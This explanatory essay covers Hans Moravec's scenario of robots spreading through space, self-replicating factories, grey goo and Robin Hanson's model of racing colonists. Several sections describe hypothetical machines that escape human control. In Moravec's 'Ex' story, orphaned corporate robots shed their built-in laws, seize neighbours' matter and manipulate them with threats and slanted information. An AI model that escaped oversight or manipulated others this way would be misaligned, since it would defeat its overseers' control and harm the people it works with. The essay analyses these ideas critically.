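# Robots competing for matter and spreading outward as a wave of computation

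## What the scenario says and where it came from

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University for much of his career, has argued since the 1970s that machines will match people in intelligence, leave the Earth and spread through space. In the 1990s he added that these machines would race one another for raw matter and turn it into more machines. Once they had claimed everything within reach, they would compete by outwitting their neighbours and rebuilding their own substance into computers. The economist Robin Hanson later modelled the race for unclaimed territory mathematically, and other writers have disputed the scenario's physics and economics.

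The most compact version is in Moravec's *The Senses Have no Future* (1997), an essay on why sight, hearing and touch will lose their value as information exchange replaces rough physical life. The expansion into space takes up only about four paragraphs.

### The sequence of 1997

The scenario begins with robots intelligent enough to design their own successors. Each generation improves on the last, and machines suited to space colonize it. Moravec describes the expansion, seen from far off, as "a wavefront that converts raw inanimate matter into mechanisms for further expansion". The *front* is the moving outer boundary of the space the machines have reached. The *frontier* is the zone at and just behind the front, where a newcomer can still take unclaimed matter. The robots compete there in "a boundless land rush".

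Once the front moves on, a robot that settled at the edge has established neighbours on every side, which Moravec calls a *surround*. It can no longer grow outward, because all the matter nearby belongs to someone. The contest becomes one of "boundary pressure, infiltration and persuasion: a battle of wits". A robot that understands matter better than its neighbour may take the neighbour's space by force or threat, or by convincingly promising that both would gain from a merger. A robot that understands minds better may hand out useful information, slanted so that whoever accepts it ends up serving the giver. *Encroachment* covers all of these ways of gaining a neighbour's space or matter. Moravec thinks the more powerful mind will almost always have the advantage.

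A robot that cannot expand can still improve what it has. It repeatedly rebuilds its body, turning idle matter, then limbs and sense organs, into computing elements, and then shrinks those elements to fit in more of them and run them faster. As its neighbours do the same, the settled region becomes a *cyberspace*. Moravec uses the word for a physical region, not the internet. Its inhabitants have rebuilt its matter into connected computers, so nearly everything that happens there is computation. The old robot bodies link up into shared hardware, and the minds move among them as software.

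Up to this point in the scenario, the thinking happens in the interior while cruder machines occupy the frontier. In the last step, cyberspace becomes powerful enough to outperform physical bodies even at the frontier. A faster wave of conversion overtakes the robots from behind, and the whole becomes "a bubble of Mind expanding at near lightspeed".

A fairly tight argument supports the turn from land rush to battle of wits, because if every neighbouring patch has an owner, a robot can grow only at an owner's expense or by making better use of its own patch. The conversion of limbs into computers also requires the premise that computing wins such contests. Moravec's examples of threats and slanted gifts illustrate how a clever robot could win, but they do not establish that it usually would.

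Moravec predicts the overtaking wave without offering a mechanism for it. Behind the front, conversion might travel as fast as a message, because hardware to receive the message is already there, but ahead of the front there is only untouched rock and gas, so something still has to arrive and build. He concedes that nobody can guess what methods the robots will use, since physicists have not yet found the exact rules underlying matter and space. He describes the robots' future materials only by analogy, saying that the new forms of matter will be to familiar particles what knitted sweaters are to tangled yarn. The analogy suggests how ordered the materials would be, but not how anyone would make them.

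### How the picture grew

Moravec built his first robot at the age of ten, from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, he tried to get a camera-guided robot across a room. He told the science-fiction writer Charles Platt, in the 1995 *Wired* profile *Superhumanism*, that by 1979 it succeeded three times out of four and took five hours to cover 90 feet. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese-language account of his life and views, he concluded that a computer running a million instructions a second could never handle the camera's images, and that computing power, more than any elegant algorithm, would determine when machines became intelligent.

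An early version of the outward spread appears in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), which describes hypothetical robot factories in the asteroids. Solar-powered machines would mine raw material and deliver it to processing plants, and robots would assemble the products into more robots and plants. A set of machines that can build a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy is called a *self-replicating machine*. If the machines reproduce faster than they wear out, their number grows exponentially. The essay ends with a civilization spreading outward from the sun, "converting non-life into mind".

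The 1978 essay describes competition among human societies, but not the race between machines. In it, the societies that automate and expand fastest come to dominate, so a country that halted its technology would lose to its rivals. Minds in space live in harmony, swapping memories until the boundaries between individuals blur. Moravec thought that if this expanding bubble of minds met another from elsewhere, the two might fuse.

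Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) brought the idea to general readers. He had plotted how much computing a dollar could buy over the previous century, from clerks with pen and paper through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to silicon chips. According to Huxiu, the line crossed the level of the human brain about forty years in the future and kept climbing. Machines would then outcompete people, take over the economy and inherit the Earth and the stars.

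Four years later, Moravec (1992) turned to the settled interior in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. He observed that as the machines' territory grows, "a smaller and smaller fraction" of it will be undeveloped frontier. He gives no calculation, but this follows from geometry. In a ball of settled space ten light-years in radius, the outermost light-year holds about 27 percent of the volume. At a radius of a hundred light-years, it holds about 3 percent. Most machines therefore end up far from the frontier, and their success depends on refining what they already hold. Moravec pictured the interior as a market in which programs trade their work for memory space and computing cycles. Some develop raw territory, while others work as agents, bankers or artists. A program that earns too little shrinks and disappears, or merges with another venture. The essay also contains his first estimates of how much a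 solar system rebuilt for storage could hold.

Moravec's second book, *Robot*, appeared in 1999 after years of delay. Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, announced it as *The Age of Mind*, due early in 1994. In 1995 Platt found Moravec looking for a publisher, and in 1997 Moravec listed it as forthcoming under the title *Mind Age*. During these years he kept changing how the scenario ended. In the *Wired* profile he described a "sphere of cyberspace with a robot shell", so physical machines still formed the outer layer. Two years later, he had cyberspace absorb the shell too. In *Robot*, according to Huxiu, everything eventually turns into an expanding sphere of pure computation, under a name that translates as "mind fire".

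### Machines without owners

The scenario requires robots that no one controls, because robots that still took orders could compete and spread only as far as their owners allowed. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) gives an economic explanation of where such robots would come from.

In this account, fully automated companies do the work on Earth by the middle of the twenty-first century, and their taxes support the human population. The companies obey the law because people have written it into their software, as an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's rules for fictional robots. They expand into space because voters heavily tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth, while jaded customers demand a constant supply of new products, which takes enormous research projects. A company can set up such a project in space at modest cost by launching a *seed*, a small package of machines and information,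 to an asteroid or a small moon. The seed uses local material and energy to grow into a research division of almost any size, which sends product designs back to the parent company and receives news of the market in return.

Then the parent company fails. Its division in space no longer has customers or pays taxes, but it still has sunlight, raw material and the ability to redesign itself. The inbuilt laws remain in its software, but they rarely apply so far from people, and they weaken further as the division alters itself without human voters having a say. Moravec coined the word *Ex* for such a machine. Some Exes start out as people. Under his plan to protect the humans who stay on Earth, anyone who wants to become a robot of unlimited powers must give up legal standing as a human and leave the planet. These ex-humans carry no compulsory laws from the start.

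Moravec described the orphaned division to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The metaphor means that selection will act on these machines once nobody directs them. He expected an ecology to form, in which some Exes would defend territory in the solar system and others would push on to nearby stars. Parasites would evolve, many of them from parts of larger beings, and if an Ex fell behind, its neighbours would probably take its space, materials and useful thoughts. He admitted that he could foresee little of this: "My imagination balks, and only crude hints emerge."

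The bankruptcy step has a weakness. When a firm fails today, its assets normally go to its creditors, and a working factory on an asteroid is a valuable asset. Moravec has to assume that nobody claims the factory, or that by then it has become too capable for anyone to claim. His other route, in which people choose to leave, avoids this problem but depends on voters passing a law. By either route, a few successes might be enough if the first Exes can multiply.

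### Dates and odds

The technological singularity, an idea that spread in the same years, also centers on machines that design better machines. Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*, used the name for the point at which intelligence greater than human takes over technical progress. Progress then speeds up and includes making still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the same runaway process in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he relied on Moravec's work for the hardware trend behind that estimate. Vinge held that all existing models fail at the singularity, but Moravec kept describing what lay beyond it, assuming that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter" however intelligent the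 competitors became.

Moravec based his own dates on a comparison with the eye. According to the 1997 essay, the human retina distinguishes about a million regions in the visual field and follows changes at about ten frames a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer operations to match the retina's work on one region in each frame, so matching the whole retina takes a billion operations a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a compromise ratio of 10,000, which gives ten trillion operations a second for a brain. He expected personal computers to reach that power by 2030, and human-like robots to follow after the industry had spent a few years on the software.

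If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold error in the compromise ratio shifts the date by less than seven years. The allowance of a few years for software is much less reliable, as Moravec's earlier forecasts show. In the 1970s he hoped for human equivalence by the mid-1980s, and in the 1978 essay he wrote of "truly smart machines by 2010". His dates changed little from 1993 on. *The Age of Robots* puts human-class robots between 2030 and 2040, and in *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. The Exes appear in a section headed "2100 and beyond", and he set no date for the front leaving the solar system.

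Moravec told Platt that his projection of the future was "at least 50 percent probable". Platt reports the figure in a passage about unemployment, so it is unclear how much of the story Moravec meant it to cover. If he meant all of it, he was making a bold claim. The expansion can be divided into six steps, each depending on the one before: land rush, surround, battle of wits, rebuilding, overtaking wave, bubble. For the whole chain to have a 50 percent chance, each step must have a chance of about 89 percent on average. This calculation leaves out the chances that human-level robots arrive and that they escape human control.

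As of late 2026, the forecast looks accurate on computing and intelligence but poor on robot bodies. Consumer graphics cards passed ten trillion operations a second years ago. Huxiu reports that Moravec, now 77 and retired, thinks AI is broadly on his schedule, though he had not expected neural networks to pass the Turing test so soon. He had assumed that engineers would write an advanced machine's motives into it piece by piece. Neural networks instead develop their abilities from data, and he now doubts that people can restrain them. In the story of the Exes, built-in laws work well on Earth and fade only in deep space. If nobody can install such laws reliably, machines could get out of control even without a bankruptcy.

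Robot bodies are well behind the schedule in *The Age of Robots*, which predicted a first generation between 2000 and 2010 that would be reliable and safe on stairs. Fortune (2025) reported in December that humanoid robots still had trouble with stairs and bottles, because such tasks demand constant correction by sight. Moravec had pointed out in 1993 that machines find perceiving and acting harder than reasoning, but he expected robots to catch up in those skills first and gain general reasoning last, in the 2030s. Robot bodies now attract heavy investment. Shah (2026), in *They're coming for our bodies*, reports that Tesla has converted car assembly lines in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, hopes to build a million a year. Shah expects the effort to fail.

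An orphaned division would have to keep an entire industry running without people, which would take more than good robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate whether AI systems could keep increasing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks they will soon be able to, while Lee thinks they may never be.

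## How a few machines could multiply into an industry

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether machines could make everything that machines need. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked the more basic question of whether a machine can build another machine as complex as itself. Everyday experience suggests that it cannot, since no number of cars could build the assembly line that makes them. Self-copying also seems to require an endless series of descriptions. The machine needs a description of itself, but that description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on.

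*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, recounts von Neumann's answer. He imagined a machine with an arm and a memory tape, moving about in a "sea" of spare parts. The tape tells the arm which parts to look for. The machine picks up parts and checks them, throwing back the wrong ones and joining the right ones together. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its own tape onto the offspring's blank tape and switches the offspring on. A builder reads the tape as instructions, and a copier duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. The tape therefore has to describe the builder and the copier but not itself, which avoids an endless regress of descriptions within descriptions. Living cells do much the same when they translate genes into proteins and separately copy their DNA.

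Von Neumann found this model hard to treat rigorously. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested a checkerboard instead, where each square holds a simple automaton that responds only to its neighbours. Von Neumann gave each square 29 possible states and showed how to design a pattern that could compute, construct other patterns and copy itself.

The proof shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but the parts in von Neumann's sea are ready-made. The NASA team illustrated why this matters with a row of industrial robots, each complete except for a fuse. The first robot "reproduces" by plugging a fuse into its neighbour. A machine that starts from rock, as Moravec's Exes would, has to do all the work that somebody else did to build those robots.

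### A factory that builds factories

The NASA team sketched such a machine for the Moon. A 100-tonne seed lands and spends a year unpacking itself into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig up soil in a ring around the factory and haul it to a chemical plant, which separates the minerals and uses acid to extract the useful elements. A fabrication section casts metal and basalt parts and finishes them with lasers. Assembly robots fit the parts into machines, paving robots melt soil into slabs for the floor, and a canopy of solar cells spreads outward as the factory grows. Each working year, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components, using about 1.7 megawatts of power.

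The team first assumed a one-year replication time and a mass of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and then checked whether the equipment would fit. Its estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes and from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mostly because of uncertainty about the chemical plant. The exercise shows that yearly replication is not absurd on paper, but it doesn't show that it would work.

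Self-replication is attractive because it saves time. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe an earlier working group's example of a 100-tonne lunar plant that has to make a million tonnes of solar cells. The job would take 6,000 years without replication, but under fourteen if the plant doubled itself every year for twelve years and only then switched to making solar cells.

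### The parts it cannot make

A system's *closure* is the share of its needs that it can supply itself. The NASA team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. To achieve all three, the system must be able to process the materials, generate the power and control the work. It must also make enough of each part quickly enough.

Closing a gap usually means adding a machine, whose own parts must also be made. The list of parts stops growing only if each part requires fewer than one new part on average. If the average is 0.5, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000. At 0.9 it grows to 10,000, and at one or more it never stops growing. Human industry as a whole evidently has closure, since people and machines together make all machines, but the team conceded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

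The team did calculate closure for raw materials. A factory built from 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of factory. One built from the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon. In both cases the first 90 percent of the material took no more than 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, and nearly all the effort went into the rest. Other studies of space manufacturing had put achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent, with the remainder made up of "vitamin parts", which are light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team thought it might be cheaper to keep shipping these from Earth.

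Importing parts from Earth works only while the industry is small. If 5 percent of each copy comes from Earth, the first copy needs 5 tonnes of imports, but the eleventh doubling needs about 5,000 tonnes. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, found that within a few decades the computer chips alone would become too expensive to launch. An orphaned division on an asteroid has no supplier, so at 95 percent closure it could repair itself only for a while.

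Metzger and colleagues propose starting with equipment that cannot replicate itself. In their spreadsheet model, about 7.7 tonnes of excavators, small chemical plants, 3D printers and humanoid robots land on the Moon first, with operators on Earth steering the robots. This equipment builds a cruder second generation, which weighs two and a half times as much for the same work because its metal is poor. Each later generation improves on the last, much as machinery on Earth did from the 1700s to the 1900s, but with the technology already known. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 percent in the third generation to 100 percent in the sixth. The process takes about 20 years and needs as little as 12 tonnes from Earth to build an industry of 156 tonnes. With 41 tonnes from Earth and faster manufacturing, the industry could reach 40,000 tonnes.

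The result depends heavily on how fast the machines can make parts. Commercial printers of the time laid down 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At that rate, a single generation might have to work for ten years, and the printers would break down before then. Metzger and colleagues expected casting and better printers to bring the rate up to a kilogram an hour. They left out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators, and they took their timetable for robot minds from Moravec. The bootstrapping needs only what Moravec called "mouse-level" robots, which learn from success and failure and which he expected by 2030.

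### Fifty-four doublings

Suppose a seed does achieve full closure. If N0 machines each make one copy in a time T, and every copy goes on to do the same, the number after a time t is

N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, or 2.4 × 10^16 times that of a 100-tonne seed. Reaching that mass takes a little over 54 doublings, so a seed that doubled every year would equal the whole belt in about 54 years. After 44 years it would hold less than a thousandth of the belt, and it would take in the rest over the last decade. Starting with ten seeds would shorten the process by only about three years. The doubling time matters far more, since doubling every two years would lengthen it to 109 years.

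Small differences in the assumptions greatly change the projected output. Freitas and Gilbreath report that the lunar factory could produce about a million tonnes a year after ten years and about four billion after eighteen, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time. If the number of factories only doubled each year, output would be 51,200 tonnes a year after ten years and 13 million after eighteen. The larger figures assume that all the factories cooperate on each new one, so that N factories finish the next in 1/N of a year. The time to reach N factories is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years, and their number grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 2. These are working years, each of which takes two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered plant stands idle through the lunar night.

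Lack of room is one of several things that would slow or stop this growth. About three billion of these factories would cover the Moon completely, and the population would pass that number during the 32nd doubling. Crowding would slow growth earlier, because a factory with neighbours on every side has nowhere to put its next copy. Two contributors to the study worked out that flat units packed together can double only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that, only the units at the edge can add new ones, and the population grows with the square of time. The NASA team answered that transport corridors could keep the inner factories supplied and useful. Corridors help within a solar system, but over longer distances the speed of light limits how fast the population can grow.

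Energy would limit how fast the industry could grow long before it limited the industry's size. The NASA design uses 17 watts per kilogram, so an industry with the mass of the asteroid belt would need about 4 × 10^22 watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the sun's output. The lunar factory uses about 150 watts per square metre of floor. Solar cells of 20 percent efficiency would yield about 270 watts per square metre in full sunlight, so a factory powered only by cells on its roof could not double in much less than seven months of sunshine. To grow faster, it would need wider collectors, which it would also have to build, or processes that use less energy per kilogram.

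Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which in a vacuum can leave only as radiation. Radiating 150 watts per square metre is easy. A factory that worked a hundred times faster would have to radiate 15,000 watts per square metre, which requires a surface at around 450 °C.

The need for rare elements would shorten exponential growth by only five to twelve years. If the belt were as hard to process as lunar soil, the 18-element factory could turn only one part in 45 of it into machinery, and the 84-element version one part in 2,984. Most of the mass would end up as slag, but the first could still double about 49 times and the second about 43.

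Copying errors are another problem. Freitas and Merkle name the error rate as perhaps the most significant obstacle to enlarging one design for a molecular assembler, because beyond some size a whole replication cycle can't realistically be expected to finish without a mistake. If a copy takes a million operations and each fails once in a million tries, 37 percent of copies come out flawless. With ten million operations at the same rate, hardly any do. A machine that inspects its work can replace a bad part and lose only time. A mistake in the instructions is more serious, because every descendant inherits it. The NASA team estimated that the lunar factory's instructions would take up to a trillion bits, but ordinary error-checking codes should catch most mistakes in them.

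Missing parts look like the most serious of these obstacles, because they can stop the process at the first copy. The others slow it, or end it only once it is already enormous.

### Copying and rebuilding

The growth formula counts identical machines, but Moravec expected identical copies to matter mainly at the start. He told Platt that a seed colony would copy itself until the machines had used up the nearby matter and were capturing all the available solar energy. Beyond that, he wrote in *The Age of Robots*, Exes would propagate "less by reproduction than reconstruction". He compared this to the radio, which changed from vacuum tubes to transistors within a few decades while keeping the same circuit plan. A machine that engineers its own future might suddenly adopt an iron skeleton, which no animal species could do.

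Reconstruction loosens some of the limits above. If a machine runs short of sulphur, or cannot make a certain bearing, it can look for a design that doesn't need it. It can also shorten its doubling time, which the formula treats as fixed. But a new design is riskier than a copy of a working machine, which will probably work. Moravec accepted this risk and expected entities that made big mistakes, or too many small ones, to perish.

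The lunar scheme of Metzger and colleagues is closer to reconstruction than to copying, because each generation makes something more advanced than itself. For this reason they avoid the word "self-replicator", and they point out that no business or industry on Earth replicates itself. Chip-making machines in a single laboratory on the Moon could supply every other site. Such an industry may well be easier to build than a factory that carries everything it needs, but it is harder to pack into a seed.

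### Runaway replicators on Earth

Replication could also go wrong on Earth. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, and warned that artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This danger became known as *grey goo*.

Robert Freitas, one of the editors of the NASA study, later estimated how fast self-replicating machines could multiply. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) describes a minimal replicator of about 70 million atoms. With two molecular arms that each place a million molecules a second, it could copy itself in about 100 seconds. The world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, 23 percent of it carbon. If nothing else interfered, a single replicator and its copies could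 turn all that carbon into replicators in about two hours.

Heat limits how fast replicators can multiply. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of them releases about 100 megajoules, and calculates how much extra heat the Earth can radiate into space at a given surface temperature. Once the replicators reach that limit, they cannot raise their total power any further. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, and growth becomes linear instead of exponential. Freitas finds that the replicators need about 20 months if they are to warm the planet by no more than about 4 °C, which he took as the threshold for immediate detection. By his formula, however, this is the length of the last doubling alone, and the whole heat-limited period takes about twice as long. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be detected sooner.

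In one of his cases, where the Earth's surface reaches 300 kelvin (27 °C), the replicators hit the heat limit after consuming 0.001 percent of living matter. The next 17 doublings take about seven months. If a defender noticed the heat early, nearly all living matter would still be intact.

Other shortages matter less. Existing designs use much more sulphur than living things do, and a shortage of it could slow replication by a factor of up to 41. Wind would take about a month to carry replicators around the world from a single release, but releasing them at many sites could cut that to hours or less. Freitas thought such machines would be so hard to design that they were very unlikely to arise by accident.

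The heat argument depends on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might need only 0.1 megajoules, and at that figure Freitas's table gives a final doubling time of about 1,000 seconds before water boils. Freitas considered such efficiency a remote prospect because no known design achieved it and living cells, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. McCluskey (2000), replying on a mailing list, questioned whether all the heat must be released where it would slow the spread.

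The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed another objection, made by the programmer Hal Finney, that Freitas gives the defenders more advanced technology than the replicators. The defenders run an immune system that checks cells across the whole planet, while the replicators are less efficient than green plants. The replicators might arrive long before any such defence. This objection doesn't affect the heat calculation, but detecting replicators early would help little if nobody could yet stop them.

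Freitas was much less worried about replicators that consume rock. Living matter supplies both carbon and fuel, but natural radioactivity in ordinary rock gives less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, and nanomachine designs need at least 100,000 watts for the same volume. Machines that convert asteroids face the same shortage, so they have to get their energy from outside the rock, in practice from sunlight or nuclear fuel.

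### Robots that build robots

Recent analyses start from the industry that already exists on Earth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast the American economy could grow if machines did all the work. He uses government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one holds. Von Neumann, in separate work, had shown how to compute the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests its output. Binder estimates that the economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output, and extra factories would have no workers to staff them.

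Binder assumes that AI can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost and argues that it could also run robots. He allows for a slow start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time and two years the second. If one task in twenty still needed people, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

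Binder's figure matches NASA's one-year replication time, but the match means little because the NASA team chose its number in advance. Binder's economy also has closure almost by definition, since it contains every industry and is on a planet with air, water and roads. His result is therefore much stronger evidence for fast growth on Earth than for a small package that could grow as fast on an asteroid.

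Binder holds technology fixed, whereas the research organisation Forethought, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), lets growth speed up as producers gain experience. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling of the robot population took a year and the pattern continued, each doubling of the growth rate would take half as long as the one before, and all of them together would take only two to ten years. Physical limits must therefore set a minimum doubling time. One reader objected that Forethought's minimum may be too short for a solar-powered factory, the same problem the lunar factory has with its roof.

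Robots today are nowhere near building more robots without people. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or publicity, so the trend may not last. Production of industrial robot arms, a mature industry that makes 570,000 a year, doubles about every eight years. These arms already help make other robots, but people run the factories and supply most of the parts. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

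The tightest bottleneck is the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would cover about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers to expand. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Their estimate leaves out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

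Laboratory work has come closer to von Neumann's sea of parts. At Columbia University in 2025, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues demonstrated what they call "robot metabolism", using motorized bars with magnets at their ends. The bars join into larger shapes, and a robot can grow by adding bars that it finds or takes from other robots. One four-sided robot picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots can grow and repair themselves with ready-made modules, but their closure is close to zero because people made the motors, batteries and magnets.

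The plans for space are much larger than anything yet demonstrated there. When SpaceX bought the AI company xAI in February 2026, it announced that it wanted to put data centres in orbit and eventually build satellites from lunar material in factories on the Moon. When Metzger and colleagues reviewed the equipment for processing lunar soil, NASA had field-tested only basic systems for producing oxygen, on Mauna Kea in Hawaii.

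## Why the fastest settlers come to dominate the frontier

Machines that can multiply have no obvious need to hurry, since a colony could fill one star system and stay there for a million years. Moravec assumed that robots would rush for new land, whatever else they wanted, and Hanson (1998) gave an argument for this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. If colonists differ in how fast they spread, then after long enough only descendants of the fastest will be at the *leading edge*, the foremost part of the frontier, where settlers meet no competitors ahead of them. Slower colonists' descendants may still thrive farther back.

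Astronomers had already used selection to argue for the opposite. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who expected that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive, and Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought that aggressive societies would destroy themselves before they could colonize much of the galaxy. These arguments are about survival at home, and they rule out expansion only if they hold for every society, because one expansive lineage that survives can fill the space the others leave alone.

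### Two lineages

The speed of a front depends on how far settlers travel in each hop and how long a whole cycle takes. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, give a formula for regions where suitable stars are always within range. If x is the length of a hop, v the speed of the ship and s the time settlers spend building the next ship, then

front speed = x / (x/v + s)

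Suppose two lineages both travel in hops of 10 light-years at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. One lineage stays 30 years at every stop, so its front advances 10 light-years every 50 years, or 0.20 light-years a year. The other stays only 20 years and advances 0.25 light-years a year. After 100,000 years, the slower lineage has travelled 20,000 light-years and the faster one 25,000. The faster lineage has already had first choice of the star systems in the 5,000 light-years ahead of the slower one. It has taken the frontier without a fight, even if the slower lineage used its extra ten years at each stop well.

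### The assumptions

Hanson pictures space as nearly empty, with scattered *oases*, such as star systems, that are rich in usable resources. Seeds land at oases, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. His argument needs four main assumptions.

Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, because an enforcer could hardly catch seeds that travel at a good fraction of the speed of light, so whoever lands first gets it. Colonists have varied or changeable goals and enough independence to act on them. The expansion has gone on for many generations. Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has it. If engines were still getting better, a colony that left late could overtake one that left early, and spreading quickly would matter less.

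To make the mathematics manageable, Hanson also assumes that oases are all alike and evenly spread, that a seed flies much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases, and that it has only one try at landing. He later added the assumption that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, because selection would have little opportunity to act over very few hops.

### The leading-edge condition

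Let T be the time from one landing to the next, including the stay and the flight. The number of seeds that one colony delivers safely to the next stop is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)

The flight takes x/v years, which leaves the colony T − x/v years to grow. R is the stock of resources it has built up by the end of that time, minus what it used for launching equipment. C is the amount of resources needed for one seed, which depends on the seed's speed and *hardness*, meaning its ability to survive dust, radiation and breakdowns. The colony therefore launches R/C seeds. A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the trip on average, and it rises with distance.

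At the leading edge every oasis ahead is free, so every seed that arrives can settle. A lineage with G below 1 dies out, so the strategy that wins the leading edge is the one with the largest x/T, the distance gained per year, among those with G ≥ 1.

The condition implies that, at a stable leading edge, one seed from each launch survives on average, whether the colony sent ten or ten trillion. If colonies at the edge had a G of 2, they could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther and still more than replace themselves. Colonies that did so would pull ahead. Going faster becomes impossible only when G has fallen to exactly 1.

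A colony must also decide when to launch. Suppose half the seeds in flight fail in each light-year, so that a hop of 10 light-years needs 1,024 seeds for one to arrive on average. A colony of the slower lineage takes ten years to set itself up, and after that the number of seeds it can launch doubles every two years. It reaches 1,024 in its thirtieth year. If it waits for another doubling, it can reach one light-year farther, but it spends two more years on the ground and two more in flight. The extra light-year therefore takes four years, less than the five that the lineage averages at 0.20 light-years a year, so waiting makes the lineage faster. If the best ores have run out and the next doubling would take four years, the extra light-year would take six years, and the colony should launch at once.

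Hanson derives the general rule that, when seeds face the same risk in every light-year, colonies at the leading edge launch only after their local growth has begun to slow. He cautiously infers that settlers who followed this rule would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here slowed. So far, that growth has sped up over the long run. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues more simply that a star system holds far more material than a probe needs to copy itself, so probes would reproduce as fast as they can. Hanson's colonies also reproduce quickly, but they gain by delaying launch while local growth is still easy.

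Harder seeds are much more likely to survive a long hop. If only one plain seed in a trillion survives, halving the risk in each light-year raises the odds to one in a million, because the number of seeds needed falls to its square root. Halving the risk again raises the odds to one in a thousand. A million seeds with the first improvement are therefore worth a trillion plain ones, so a colony would use up to a million times as many resources to make each improved seed.

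Seeds also fly faster than the wave they belong to, because the wave's average speed includes the time spent on the ground. In the example, seeds fly at 0.5 light-years a year, while the fronts move at 0.20 and 0.25.

The trillion-to-a-million rule holds only for a constant risk per light-year, and Hanson found that this assumption gives a nonsensical result behind the leading edge. A seed there would always find less competition by flying on than by landing early, so no seed would ever land. He attributes this to his assumption that colonists care only about average outcomes. The rule that one seed survives per launch doesn't depend on constant risk.

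### Life at the edge and behind it

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described the lives that such a race would produce a million years from now. "Hardscrapple" is his term for a tough life without luxuries. Colonists at the leading edge use almost all their resources to grow or travel faster, and they ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. They all behave much alike because those with noticeably slower strategies have fallen behind.

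The fastest settlers readily accept risks that strike one seed at a time, because such losses average out across a wide frontier, but they are warier of dangers that could destroy a whole region at once. Oases become scarce beyond the rim of a galaxy, so colonists near the rim would slow down and build up reserves for the crossing, and a dwarf galaxy on the way would be a valuable stop.

Small delays accumulate, and most lineages eventually fall back into regions where others have already taken many of the oases. To describe their choices, Hanson multiplies G by the chance that a seed will find its target still free and by the value of holding a colony at that place and time. In the resulting equilibrium, each generation behind the edge stays longer at its oasis and delivers more seeds than its parents did, but falls further behind. If hardness is fixed, its seeds also fly more slowly. As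 free oases become scarcer, colonists accept poorer ones and devote more resources to learning which targets are still free.

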